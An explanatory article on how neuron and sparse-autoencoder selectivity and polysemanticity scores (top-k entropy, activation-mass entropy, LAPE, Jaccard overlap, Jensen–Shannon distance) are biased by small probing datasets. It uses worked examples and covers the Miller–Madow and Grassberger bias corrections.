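# Sample-Size Limits on Neuron Selectivity and Polysemanticity Scores

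## What do entropy and overlap scores say about a neuron?

Neuron selectivity and polysemanticity scores measure how narrowly a single unit of an artificial neural network responds to its inputs. One unit in an image classifier may respond to pictures of dogs and little else, while another responds to dogs, cars and handwriting. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, rely on these scores because a modern network has far too many units to inspect by hand. They compute each score from a limited set of labelled examples, and the size of that set limits what they can conclude from it.

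### Neurons, concepts and probing datasets

A neural network processes an image or a sentence in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron in a language model in the same way. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input.

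Many researchers now also score units in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to represent the original network's activations with a larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Its designers hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable thing. The scores described here apply to latents in exactly the same way as to neurons.

A concept is a property of inputs that people can label, such as "red" or "sports news". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units with no natural human description. A score can only use labelled concepts. If a neuron responds to one coherent thing that nobody labelled, its activations will spread across the available labels and it will look less selective than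 it is.

To score a neuron, a researcher first chooses a list of concepts, called the concept set, and then collects inputs that contain them. A labelled input that contains a concept is an exemplar of that concept, and all the labelled inputs together form the probing dataset. The examples below use a toy concept set of dog, car, tree and bread.

### Selective, diffuse and polysemantic neurons

A selective neuron responds to one concept and little else. A diffuse neuron's response does not depend on which of the labelled concepts is present. It may be active all the time, at random, or in response to something outside the concept set. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and bread, but not to others, such as cars and trees.

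Barez and colleagues define polysemanticity more strictly than most scores can check. The neuron's activation must be large for inputs that carry two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must change the network's behaviour with respect to both. Entropy and overlap scores address only the first condition, because they describe how a neuron correlates with labels. A neuron can correlate with a label even if the rest of the network doesn't use its activation.

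Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and people often confuse it with superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. (A feature, roughly, is the network's internal representation of a concept.) If a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, some neurons must take part in several. Superposition therefore leads to polysemantic neurons. But Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a paper on how language models encode concepts, attributes that result to the random starting weights, which can place a neuron near several concepts before training begins. A high polysemanticity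 score, even a perfectly accurate one, therefore does not prove superposition.

### Entropy of the concepts in a top-k list

The oldest way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the k inputs that activate it most, called its top-k list. Counting how often each concept appears in the list and computing the entropy of those counts gives a score.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over categories. If p(c) is the share that falls to concept c, the entropy is

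H = − Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over all C concepts and a concept with a share of zero adds nothing. When one concept takes everything, H is 0. When all C concepts take equal shares, H reaches its maximum, log C. The base of the logarithm sets the unit: natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For four concepts the maximum is 2 bits or 1.39 nats, and for 1,000 concepts it is about 10 bits or 6.9 nats. An entropy score means little until one knows both the unit and C, so some researchers divide by the maximum and report a number between 0 and 1.

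On the toy concept set, a top-8 list of eight dogs has an entropy of 0 bits, and a list with two exemplars of each concept has 2 bits, the maximum. A list of four dogs and four loaves of bread has 1 bit, so the polysemantic neuron scores halfway between the selective and the diffuse one. A top-15 list with twelve dogs and one exemplar of each other concept has nearly the same entropy, 1.04 bits, although most people would call that neuron a slightly noisy dog detector. A middling entropy therefore does not by itself distinguish a neuron with two meanings from a neuron with one meaning and some stray responses.

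*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more elaborate score of this type, Concept Polysemanticity Entropy, and applied it to channels of image classifiers. A channel is a neuron that a convolutional network repeats across the whole image. For each channel, they collect the 15 image patches most strongly tied to it. GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, then describes each patch with three short labels, or "concept atoms", such as "shark" or "water". A second language model removes atoms with duplicate meanings. The score is the entropy of the atom frequencies divided by the logarithm of the number of distinct atoms.

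This score has no fixed concept set, because the describing model supplies the concepts as it goes. One channel whose patches mostly showed sharks and water scored 0.81, and a visibly more mixed channel scored 0.95. Yu and colleagues also asked people which channel was more polysemantic in each of 300 pairs. Their choices matched the score in 75 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So the score tracks differences that people can see, but only roughly.

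### Entropy of activation mass

A top-k list leaves out every input below rank k, which is most of the data, and gives its first and last entries equal weight even if one activation is ten times the other. The alternative is to add up the neuron's activations over all exemplars of each concept, which gives the concept's "activation mass", and then compute the entropy of these totals.

Suppose the probing dataset has two exemplars per concept, and a neuron's activations are 9 and 7 for the dogs, 2 and 1 for the cars, 1 and 0 for the trees, and 0 and 0 for the bread. The activations total 20, so the concepts' shares are 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and the entropy is 0.88 bits (0.61 nats). The shares only make sense if no activation is negative. SAE latents are usually non-negative by design, but ordinary neurons often have negative activations.

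*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) calls this score concept-label entropy. Its concepts are the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it scores the latents of SAEs inside an image classifier. A latent active for a single class scores 0, and one that responds uniformly across all classes scores log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. A latent for fox heads, which was active for only two classes, scored near the bottom of the range (an even split between two classes would give 0.69 nats). Latents for fur and for white shirts scored much higher, because many classes contain fur or shirts.

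The fur latent responds to one easily named thing. Its entropy is high only because the concept set lists animals and objects and has no entry for "fur". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accordingly read the score as a measure of how class-specific a latent is. Reading it as a polysemanticity score would wrongly label the fur latent polysemantic.

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. It tests whether neurons become more specialised in language models trained with most layers keeping only the 64 largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Its token entropy treats each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary (words or pieces of words) as a separate concept, so the maximum is log 32,000, or 10.4 nats. Token entropy was around 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of an ordinary model and 6 to 7 in the sparse layers of the modified models.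 Assuming these figures are in nats, an entropy of 6 to 7 is equivalent to a neuron spreading its activation evenly over about 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with 11,000 or more for the ordinary model. The neurons in the sparse layers were therefore much more specialised, but still far from representing one concept each.

Scores based on mass also depend on how often each concept appears in the dataset. If the dataset holds twice as many dogs as cars, a neuron with the same activation on every input will give dogs twice the mass of cars, and its entropy will fall short of the maximum even though it doesn't select for either concept. Dividing each concept's total by its number of exemplars removes the imbalance. The token entropy formula, as Takahashi and colleagues print it, divides by the length of the whole corpus instead, so common tokens get larger shares than rare ones.

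Token entropy also does not account for meaning, so a neuron that responds to "job", "work" and "career" looks as spread out as one that responds to three unrelated words. Takahashi and colleagues therefore add a second score, semantic entropy. They first select the tokens that activate the neuron above a cut-off, set at 70 per cent of the 99.9th percentile of its average activations. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of selected tokens, which measures how closely the model's vectors for the two tokens align. They sort the pairs into bins by similarity, weight each pair by how common its tokens are, and take the entropy over the bins in bits. With eight bins, the maximum would be log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

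Semantic entropy measures whether the similarities between pairs of tokens are alike. Takahashi and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the neuron responds to a coherent group of tokens, but tokens that are all equally unrelated would also fill a single bin and score 0. Ruling this out requires checking which bin the pairs fell into.

Image researchers also still use mass entropy. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) report an "impurity" score for the SAE latents in *CFM*, a model whose decisions are explained through those latents. Impurity is the entropy of a latent's normalised activation across object parts that people have outlined in photographs. They also use an overlap measure, which compares the region where a latent is active with the outlined region of a part.

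### Overlap between the neurons of two concepts

Entropy scores start from a neuron and ask how its response divides over concepts. Overlap scores usually start from the concepts. For each one, the researcher lists the neurons that respond to it most, its salient neurons, and then measures how far the lists coincide. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For two sets A and B it is

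J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If "dog" and "car" have five salient neurons each and share two of them, J is 2/8, or 0.25. Identical sets give 1 and sets with no common member give 0.

Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each concept in a dataset, then computed the intersection over union of all the lists at once. On a dataset that labels words with four parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the neurons that appeared on any list for the language model Gemma-2-2B appeared on all four. The figure was about 18 per cent for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and lower still for one with about 65,000. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the overlap for the language model itself was only about 9 per cent. But a neuron has to appear on 14 lists to count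 as shared on DBpedia and on only four in the part-of-speech dataset, so the lower overlap does not show that the model's neurons are more selective for encyclopedia topics than for parts of speech.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses a similar score with a much looser cut-off. A neuron counts as salient for a class if it is among the top 30 per cent for that class, and as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, more than 60 per cent of the salient neurons in the language model GPT-2 were common to both classes. The paper treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random sets of that size would share 30 per cent of their members on average, and both classes are English prose about films. A neuron that responds to film reviews in general will be salient for both. It is diffuse relative to the two labels, but an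 overlap score counts it the same way as a neuron that has one role in praise and another in complaint.

### Distance between activation distributions

Membership of a list is all or nothing, so it can miss differences in how strongly a neuron responds to each concept. For example, a neuron might be strongly active for both dogs and cars, but if its activation is always between 2 and 3 for cars and between 6 and 7 for dogs, you can tell the two apart perfectly from its value. Fereidouni and colleagues raise this objection to their own overlap figures and propose a score that compares the whole distribution of activations for each concept.

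The score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For k concepts, let f₁ to fₖ be the neuron's activation distributions, one per concept, and let M be their average. Then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ),

the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. If the distributions coincide, averaging changes nothing and the result is 0. If they do not overlap at all, the result is log k. Fereidouni and colleagues take the square root and divide by the square root of log₂ k, which yields a distance between 0 and 1. The direction is the reverse of the other scores: here a high value suggests a selective neuron.

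Suppose we sort activations into "high" and "low", and a neuron is high for 90 per cent of dogs and 10 per cent of cars. The average of the two distributions is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits, and the distance is its square root, 0.73.

By this measure, the average neuron in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.343 on the part-of-speech data, while the average latent scored 0.539 in the smaller SAE and 0.600 in the larger. The overlap scores give the same ranking. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase single concepts by damping activations in proportion to how typical they were of the concept. This worked better on SAE latents than on the model's neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, which is some evidence that the distance reflects a difference that matters in practice, for whole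 layers if not for single neurons.

### A score is an estimate

All of these formulas use true probabilities, such as the share of a neuron's response that goes to dogs, or the distribution of its activations on cars, over all the inputs the network might receive. Researchers don't know these probabilities, so they use the frequencies observed in a probing dataset instead, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Two teams can therefore apply the same formula to the same neuron and get different scores because their datasets contain different pictures of dogs.

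The choice of data can greatly affect a score. Wittenmayer and colleagues scored the same latents from the same network on two collections of images with different photographs and annotated parts. The average impurity was about 0.33 on one collection and about 0.54 on the other.

The number of patches also matters, sometimes because of how a score is defined. Concept Polysemanticity Entropy is again an example. When a list of 15 patches yields fewer than 15 distinct atoms, Yu and colleagues add dummy atoms, each with a count of one, to reach 15. Suppose a channel is perfectly consistent, so the describing model returns the same three atoms for every patch. Three atoms with a count of 15 and twelve dummies with a count of one give a score of 0.70. With 150 patches, and padding scaled up to 150 atoms, the same channel would score 0.52. In practice, Yu and colleagues found scores between 0.5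 and 1, which readers will misjudge if they expect a clean channel to score near 0.

Fereidouni and colleagues assign the maximum distance score of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to a single concept. This is clearly right for a latent that is active on thousands of dogs and on nothing else, but a latent that is active on exactly one input in the entire dataset also scores 1.

With enough exemplars of every concept, a selective neuron's entropy is near 0 and a diffuse neuron's is near log C, so the two are easy to tell apart. With only one entry in the top-k list, entropy is 0 whether the neuron is selective or diffuse. Real probing datasets fall between these extremes. How large must a dataset be for selective and diffuse neurons to receive different scores?

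## How does the number of exemplars per concept distort entropy scores?

Having too few exemplars per concept distorts the two main kinds of entropy score in opposite directions. It makes selective neurons look diffuse when entropy is computed from a top-k list, and it makes rarely active, diffuse neurons look selective when entropy is computed from the shares of a neuron's activity. A researcher who doesn't know which distortion applies can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

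The worked examples below use 50 concepts with n exemplars each, and no input contains more than one concept. Entropies are in nats, so a diffuse neuron has a true entropy of ln 50, or 3.91. A "perfect detector" is more active on every exemplar of its own concept than on any other input, and its activations on the other inputs are unrelated to their labels.

### Lists longer than the supply of exemplars

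Suppose a researcher takes the top 20 inputs for each neuron (k = 20) but has only one exemplar of each concept. Each neuron's 20 inputs then come from 20 different concepts, so its entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Every neuron in the network gets this same score, including the perfect detector and the diffuse neuron, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

With five exemplars per concept, a perfect dog detector ranks all five dogs at the top of its 20-input list, and inputs without dogs fill the other 15 places. The dogs have a share of 0.25, which contributes 0.25 × ln 4, or 0.35 nats, to the entropy. If the other 15 inputs all showed different concepts, each would have a share of 0.05 and together they would contribute 2.25 nats, for a total of 2.59. A random draw repeats some concepts, which lowers the average total to about 2.48. A diffuse neuron, whose whole list is a random draw,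 averages 2.79, only about 0.3 nats more than the perfect detector.

The problem disappears when n reaches 20, because the dogs can fill the entire list. The table gives average scores for k = 20, along with the lowest possible score.

| Exemplars per concept (n) | Lowest possible score | Perfect detector | Diffuse neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 2.79 |
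| 10 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.76 |

People who evaluate search engines have long dealt with the same limit. A common measure, precision at 20, is the fraction of the first 20 results that are relevant. Stanford NLP gives the example of a collection with only eight relevant documents, where even a perfect search engine can't score above 0.4. R-precision avoids this limit by counting only as many results as there are relevant documents. The equivalent for a neuron is to set k no higher than n.

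The figures for the perfect detector assume that chance decides which other inputs fill its list, which may not hold in practice. An SAE latent for dogs may have an activation of exactly zero on every input without a dog, so all of those inputs tie for sixth place. If the software breaks ties by position in the file, and the file lists the inputs concept by concept, three complete concepts will fill the 15 remaining places, and the latent will score 1.39 instead of 2.48. The inputs that fill the list may also resemble the neuron's concept (wolves for a dog detector, for example), which would lower the score by making repeated concepts more common.

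### The entropy floor

The lowest possible score follows from a short argument. No concept can take more than n of the k places in a list, so every share p(c) is at most n/k, and −ln p(c) is at least ln(k/n). Entropy is the average of −ln p(c), weighted by the shares, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest thing it averages. Therefore

H ≥ ln(k/n)

whenever k is greater than n. When k is n or less, the argument sets no floor above 0.

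A list reaches this floor only if it contains every exemplar of k/n concepts and nothing else. (If n does not divide k, the lowest possible score is slightly above the formula's value.) For n = 5 and k = 20, a neuron that responds to four concepts can produce such a list and score ln 4, or 1.39, while the perfect detector of a single concept averages 2.48.

So an overlong list blurs the difference between neurons and can even reverse their order. Researchers usually sort neurons by entropy and study those with the lowest scores. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) does this with lists of 30 images. On a dataset where k is four times n, the lowest-scoring neurons would be ones that respond to four concepts, and a researcher would report them as the most selective in the network.

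### Choosing a shorter list

The floor depends on k as well as n, so a researcher with few exemplars can lower it by shortening the list. With five exemplars per concept, the perfect detector averages 2.48 and the diffuse neuron 2.79 at k = 20. These scores fall to 1.48 and 2.20 at k = 10, and to 0 and 1.57 at k = 5. A list of all 250 inputs gives every neuron a score of exactly ln 50.

But short lists have their own problems. A list of five can only divide among concepts in seven ways, from five of one concept to one each of five, so the score takes just seven values. A short list also leaves out a neuron's weaker responses. Suppose a neuron's activation is around 9 for dogs and around 7 for bread. With n = 5 and k = 5, its list contains only dogs and it scores 0, the same as a perfect dog detector. At k = 10, the list also includes bread and the score rises to ln 2, or 0.69. But a list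 that long gives the perfect dog detector a score of 1.48. With only five exemplars per concept, no list length gives the one-concept neuron a score of 0 and the two-concept neuron a reliably higher one.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) provides some evidence that this choice matters in practice. It ranks neurons in an image classifier by a different score, also based on their top image patches. The rankings became more stable with more patches, but they still depended on the number of patches throughout the range tested.

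In the table above, the perfect detector's score reaches its true value of 0 at n = 20, but the diffuse neuron's score stays near 2.76, far below its true entropy of 3.91. Adding exemplars doesn't help, since a list of 20 can never have an entropy above ln 20. Even a million exemplars per concept would leave the average at about 2.75. This is a separate problem, and it is much more serious for scores that don't use lists.

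### Rarely active neurons that look selective

Activation-share entropy can use either the sum of a neuron's activations, as in the mass scores described earlier, or the number of times the neuron fires (has an activation above zero). In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used version that counts firings and treats languages as the concepts. For each neuron, they measure the fraction of tokens in each language on which it fires, rescale these fractions to add up to one, and compute the entropy, which they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE). *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to ordinary neurons and, in an adapted form, to SAE latents.

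With this kind of score, a perfect detector that fires only on dogs scores 0 whether the dataset has five dogs or five thousand. There is no list to fill, so inputs on which the detector doesn't fire add nothing to the score.

A diffuse neuron that fires at random on 2 per cent of inputs has a true entropy of 3.91 nats. With five exemplars of each concept, there are 250 inputs and the neuron fires about five times. Five firings can fall on at most five concepts, so the score can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The neuron sometimes fires more or less often than that, and its average score is about 1.5 nats. A neuron that divided its activity evenly between four or five concepts would score about the same. In about 3 per cent of datasets, the random neuron's firings all fall on one concept, usually because it fired only once, and it scores 0, the same as a perfect detector.

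| Exemplars per concept (n) | Inputs | Expected firings | Average score | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 5 | about 1.5 | 3.91 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | about 3.35 | 3.91 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 500 | about 3.86 | 3.91 |

Researchers who use LAPE know about this problem. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, discard inactive neurons because they "achieve low entropy trivially". A neuron whose true firing rate was equally tiny in every language would have maximum true entropy, and would get a low score only if the corpus happened to catch a handful of its firings.

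Their strict filter keeps a neuron only if its firing rate in at least one language reaches the 95th percentile of rates pooled across all neurons and languages. Tang and colleagues use this percentile, as does *Language Arithmetics* (2025), a later paper on finding and manipulating language neurons. For the largest model Tang and colleagues studied, the cut-off was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

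This filter removes neurons with too few firings, but it also removes many others. A neuron that fires on 30 per cent of Japanese tokens and nothing else would fail the test, although it is highly selective. Tang and colleagues also didn't need such a high cut-off to deal with small samples. They used 100 million tokens per language, so a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 still fires about 10,000 times in each language. The filter makes more sense as a way to find neurons that are important to a language than as a correction for limited data. Using it to score SAE latents is especially risky, because latents are meant to fire rarely.

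### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average, so the errors from small datasets don't cancel out. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) sets out the proof. The difference between an estimate's average and the true value is its bias, so the plug-in estimate has a downward bias.

In the simplest case, a neuron responds equally to dogs and bread and has fired only twice. Its true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Half the time, the two firings fall on different concepts and the estimate is correct. Otherwise, both fall on the same concept and the estimate is 0, so the average estimate is 0.35. Overestimates can't offset the zeros because 0.69 is the maximum entropy for two concepts.

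The general proof uses Jensen's inequality. A concept with share p contributes −p ln p to the entropy. This function is concave, so a straight line between any two points on its graph lies below the graph. Averaging the function over several different values of p therefore gives less than the function at their average. The observed share varies from one dataset to the next, but its mean over many datasets is the true share. Because of this variation, each concept's estimated contribution is too low on average, and adding up these shortfalls gives the downward bias in the entropy.

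How large is it? According to Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, the psychologist George Miller worked out the main term in 1955. Let p(c) be the true shares, q(c) the observed shares, K the number of concepts with a true share above zero, and N the number of observations. Arora and colleagues derive the result by splitting the plug-in entropy into two parts:

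− Σ q(c) ln q(c) = − Σ q(c) ln p(c) − D, where D = Σ q(c) ln( q(c) / p(c) ).

The first part is linear in the observed shares q(c). Since each q(c) equals p(c) on average, this part averages to the true entropy. The whole bias therefore comes from D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed shares are from the true ones and is never negative.

When the observed shares are close to the true ones, D is approximately

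Σ ( q(c) − p(c) )² / 2p(c).

The average of the squared error (q(c) − p(c))² is the variance of an observed share, which for N independent observations is p(c)(1 − p(c))/N. Substituting this in, p(c) cancels and each concept contributes (1 − p(c))/2N. There are K concepts and their shares add up to one, so the sum is (K − 1)/2N. To a first approximation,

average plug-in entropy ≈ true entropy − (K − 1)/(2N).

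For the random neuron with 500 firings, the formula gives a bias of 49/1,000, or about 0.05 nats. This accounts for the score of 3.86 in the table.

The formula also explains why the bias makes neurons harder to tell apart. A perfect detector fires on one concept, so K is 1 and the bias is zero. A diffuse neuron has the largest possible K and therefore the largest bias. With few firings, the diffuse neuron's score falls towards the perfect detector's score, which stays the same. Top-k entropy narrows the gap from both ends, because the diffuse neuron's score comes out too low when a list is a sample of only k observations, and the floor pushes the perfect detector's score up.

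### Where the formula stops working

The formula is a good approximation only when N is large. For the random neuron with 50 firings, it predicts a bias of 0.49 nats, while the true bias is about 0.57. With five firings, it predicts 4.9 nats, which is more than the entire entropy, while the true bias is about 2.35.

Jiao and colleagues describe a refinement by Harris, which adds a second term that depends on the sum of 1/p(c). For the random neuron with 50 firings, this brings the predicted bias to 0.57, which is almost exactly right. But 1/p(c) becomes very large for concepts with very small shares. Suppose 90 per cent of a noisy dog detector's firings are on dogs and the rest fall evenly on the other 49 concepts. With 100 firings, the actual bias is about 0.17 nats. Miller's formula gives 0.25, and Harris's term makes the prediction worse by raising it to 0.45. Researchers want to find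 neurons like this one, which respond mostly to one concept but have some stray firings.

Jiao and colleagues give an upper limit on the error that is a safer guide for small samples. It implies that the bias can't exceed ln(1 + (K − 1)/N), whatever the true shares are. For 50 concepts and five firings, the limit is 2.38 nats, barely above the true bias. They also show that the plug-in estimate is reliable for every possible distribution only if N is much larger than K.

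Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, call the opposite situation the undersampled regime. In this regime, there are so few observations that many categories never appear, and a concept that never appears contributes nothing to the estimate even if the neuron responds to it. Archer and colleagues note that no estimator of entropy is free of bias, so estimating the bias and adding it back cannot remove it completely.

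### Scatter around the average

Bias is the average error of an entropy estimate over many hypothetical datasets, but a researcher has only one dataset. The variance measures how much the estimate changes from dataset to dataset, and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of that change in nats.

For the random neuron with n = 5, the standard deviation of the entropy score is about 0.5 nats. Most of this variation comes from differences in the number of firings. With two firings on different concepts, the neuron scores 0.69, and with nine it scores around 2.1. Two diffuse neurons with identical behaviour can therefore receive very different scores from the same dataset because one happened to fire more often. With 500 firings, the standard deviation is about 0.01.

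Entropy scores scatter more for neurons between the extremes. The noisy dog detector with 500 firings has a bias of about 0.05 nats and a standard deviation of about 0.08, because its few stray firings make up most of its entropy and their number varies a lot between datasets. According to Jiao and colleagues, the worst-case squared error is the sum of a bias part proportional to K²/N² and a variance part proportional to (ln K)²/N, provided that N is at least 15 times K. A hundred times more firings would therefore cut the bias by a factor of 100 but the standard deviation by only a factor of ten, so scatter tends to replace bias as the main source of error as firings become plentiful.

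### What counts as an observation

Using the dataset size as N in these formulas can underestimate the bias. For the random neuron at n = 5, setting N = 250 gives a bias of about 0.1 nats, but the actual bias is more than 2 nats.

The reason is that the score estimates how a neuron's activity divides over concepts, and an input on which the neuron doesn't fire contains no activity to divide. It helps to show how rarely the neuron fires, but firing rate and entropy are different things. So N is the number of firings, which is the neuron's firing rate multiplied by the size of the dataset. (A neuron that fires on nearly every input is a partial exception. Its firing count hardly varies from concept to concept, so the bias is smaller than the formula predicts.)

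The number of firings in the same dataset can vary widely between units. In a dataset of 25,000 inputs, a neuron that fires on 2 per cent of them has 500 firings. An SAE latent that fires on 0.1 per cent has 25, so its entropy can't exceed ln 25, or 3.22, even if it fires at random. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the latent is more selective. Any comparison between SAEs and ordinary neurons, or between sparse and dense models, has this problem, because sparser units have fewer firings and their scores are therefore biased further downward.

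Takahashi and colleagues reported token entropies of 6 to 7 nats for sparse layers. A neuron that fires on 1,000 tokens can't score above 6.9 nats, however little its response depends on which token it receives. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the low scores are good evidence of specialisation only if each neuron in the sparse layers fired far more than 32,000 times.

For top-k entropy, N is k, so a bigger dataset changes which inputs appear on the list but not how many. k must be no larger than n to avoid the floor, and much larger than the number of concepts to reduce the bias. Both conditions can hold only if each concept has many more exemplars than there are concepts.

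For activation mass, the number of firings is still too generous, because a few large activations can dominate the total. If the size of an activation has nothing to do with the concept, the bias formula holds with N replaced by an effective number of firings:

effective N = (sum of activations)² / (sum of squared activations).

Five equal activations give an effective N of 5. The toy neuron from earlier, with activations of 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1, has an effective N of 400/136, or about 2.9. Mass entropy therefore has a larger bias than a simple count of firings from the same data.

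All of these numbers depend on the observations being independent. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, train an SAE on an image model that divides each picture into 196 patches. If a latent fires on 50 patches of one dog photograph, counting them as 50 observations would greatly overstate the evidence, because they all show the same dog. The same applies to neighbouring tokens in a document. A safer value for N is the number of separate images or documents in which a neuron fires.

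### Which scores have which problem

Some scores mix the two methods. Lim and colleagues collect the images that most activate each latent, then compute the entropy of their labels, weighting each image by its activation. The weighting largely removes the floor. If the images that fill out a dog latent's list don't activate it, they get no weight and the latent scores 0. But the list still limits the number of observations, so a latent that fires on three images can't score above ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

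Lim and colleagues also report how often and how strongly each latent fires. They found a large cluster of latents that fire rarely and weakly, and many of the high-entropy latents in that cluster had no recognisable meaning. A low entropy in that cluster needs more caution than the same entropy in a latent that fires often, because a meaningless latent that fires only a few times could also have low entropy.

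| Score | What N counts | Can selective neurons look diffuse? | Can diffuse neurons look selective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of concepts in a top-k list | Places in the list (k) | Yes, if k is greater than n; no neuron can score below ln(k/n) | Scores come out too low and can't exceed ln k, even in a huge dataset |
| Entropy of firings, such as LAPE | Firings | No | Yes, if firings are few compared with the number of concepts |
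| Entropy of activation mass | Effective firings, fewer if some activations are much larger than others | No | Yes, and more easily than with a count of firings |
| Activation-weighted entropy of a top-k list, as in Lim and colleagues | Active inputs in the list, at most k | Only if the inputs that fill out the list have substantial activations | Yes, if few inputs in the list are active; scores can't exceed ln k |

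## Can a statistical correction repair an entropy score from few exemplars?

A statistical correction can remove most of the downward bias from an entropy score once a neuron has fired about as many times as there are concepts. With far fewer firings, the corrected score depends mainly on an assumption about the concepts the neuron hasn't fired on yet. Statistical corrections don't fix errors with other causes, such as the floor that an overlong top-k list puts on the score.

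The examples again use 50 concepts and entropies in nats. Several use the same counts, from a neuron that has fired ten times, six times on dogs and once each on cars, trees, bread and boats. The plug-in entropy of these counts is 1.23. This is also the neuron's true entropy if it responds only to these five concepts, in these proportions. But if 60 per cent of its firings are on dogs and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49 concepts, its true entropy is 2.23, and ten firings would usually produce counts much like these.

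### Miller–Madow

The plug-in estimate is too low by roughly (K − 1)/2N, so the obvious remedy is to add that amount back. The difficulty is that nobody knows K, the number of concepts the neuron truly responds to. The usual version, given by Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, replaces K with the number of occupied concepts, meaning those on which the neuron has fired at least once:

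Miller–Madow entropy = plug-in entropy + (occupied concepts − 1)/(2N).

The table has five occupied concepts and ten firings, so the correction is 4/20, or 0.20, and the entropy rises from 1.23 to 1.43.

The Miller–Madow correction always adds less than half a nat, because the number of concepts a neuron fires on can't exceed its number of firings. For a neuron that fires at random, the plug-in entropy from five firings is 2.36 nats too low on average, and the correction recovers only 0.38 nats. Mesner (2025) explains in *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* that the correction fails when the number of categories is large or unknown, because categories missing from the sample then cause most of the bias.

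Jiao and colleagues instead define the correction with the full number of categories. With five firings, that version adds 4.9 nats to every neuron's score. A perfect dog detector would then score 4.9 instead of 0, which is above the highest possible entropy of 3.91.

### Grassberger's estimator

Grassberger (2008), in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, changes the logarithm in the entropy formula. If n(c) is the number of firings on concept c, his estimate is

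H = G(N) − (1/N) Σ n(c) G(n(c)),

where G is a sequence of numbers that gets closer to the natural logarithm as the counts grow. For even counts the two nearly agree: G(6) is 1.80, compared with 1.79 for ln 6. For odd counts G is lower: G(1) is −1.27, compared with 0 for ln 1, and G(3) is 0.73, compared with 1.10 for ln 3. A concept with a single firing therefore raises the entropy by about 1.27/N, and a concept with a larger odd number of firings raises it by slightly more than 1/N. In the ten-firing table, the four concepts with a single firing supply nearly all of the correction, and the estimate is 1.73.

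The derivation assumes that no category has a large share, which isn't true of a dog detector. Replacing ln N with G(N), as Grassberger recommends for finite samples, corrects the largest resulting error. The table below gives average estimates for exact numbers of firings. The noisy dog detector is the earlier one, with 90 per cent of its firings on dogs.

| Neuron | Firings | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | True entropy |
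|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 1.55 | 1.94 | 2.51 | 3.91 |
| Random | 50 | 3.35 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Random | 500 | 3.86 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Noisy dog detector | 100 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Grassberger's estimator removes more than 90 per cent of the random neuron's bias at 50 firings, but still leaves an error of 1.4 nats at five. Grassberger warns that the estimator breaks down when the average number of observations per category is much smaller than one.

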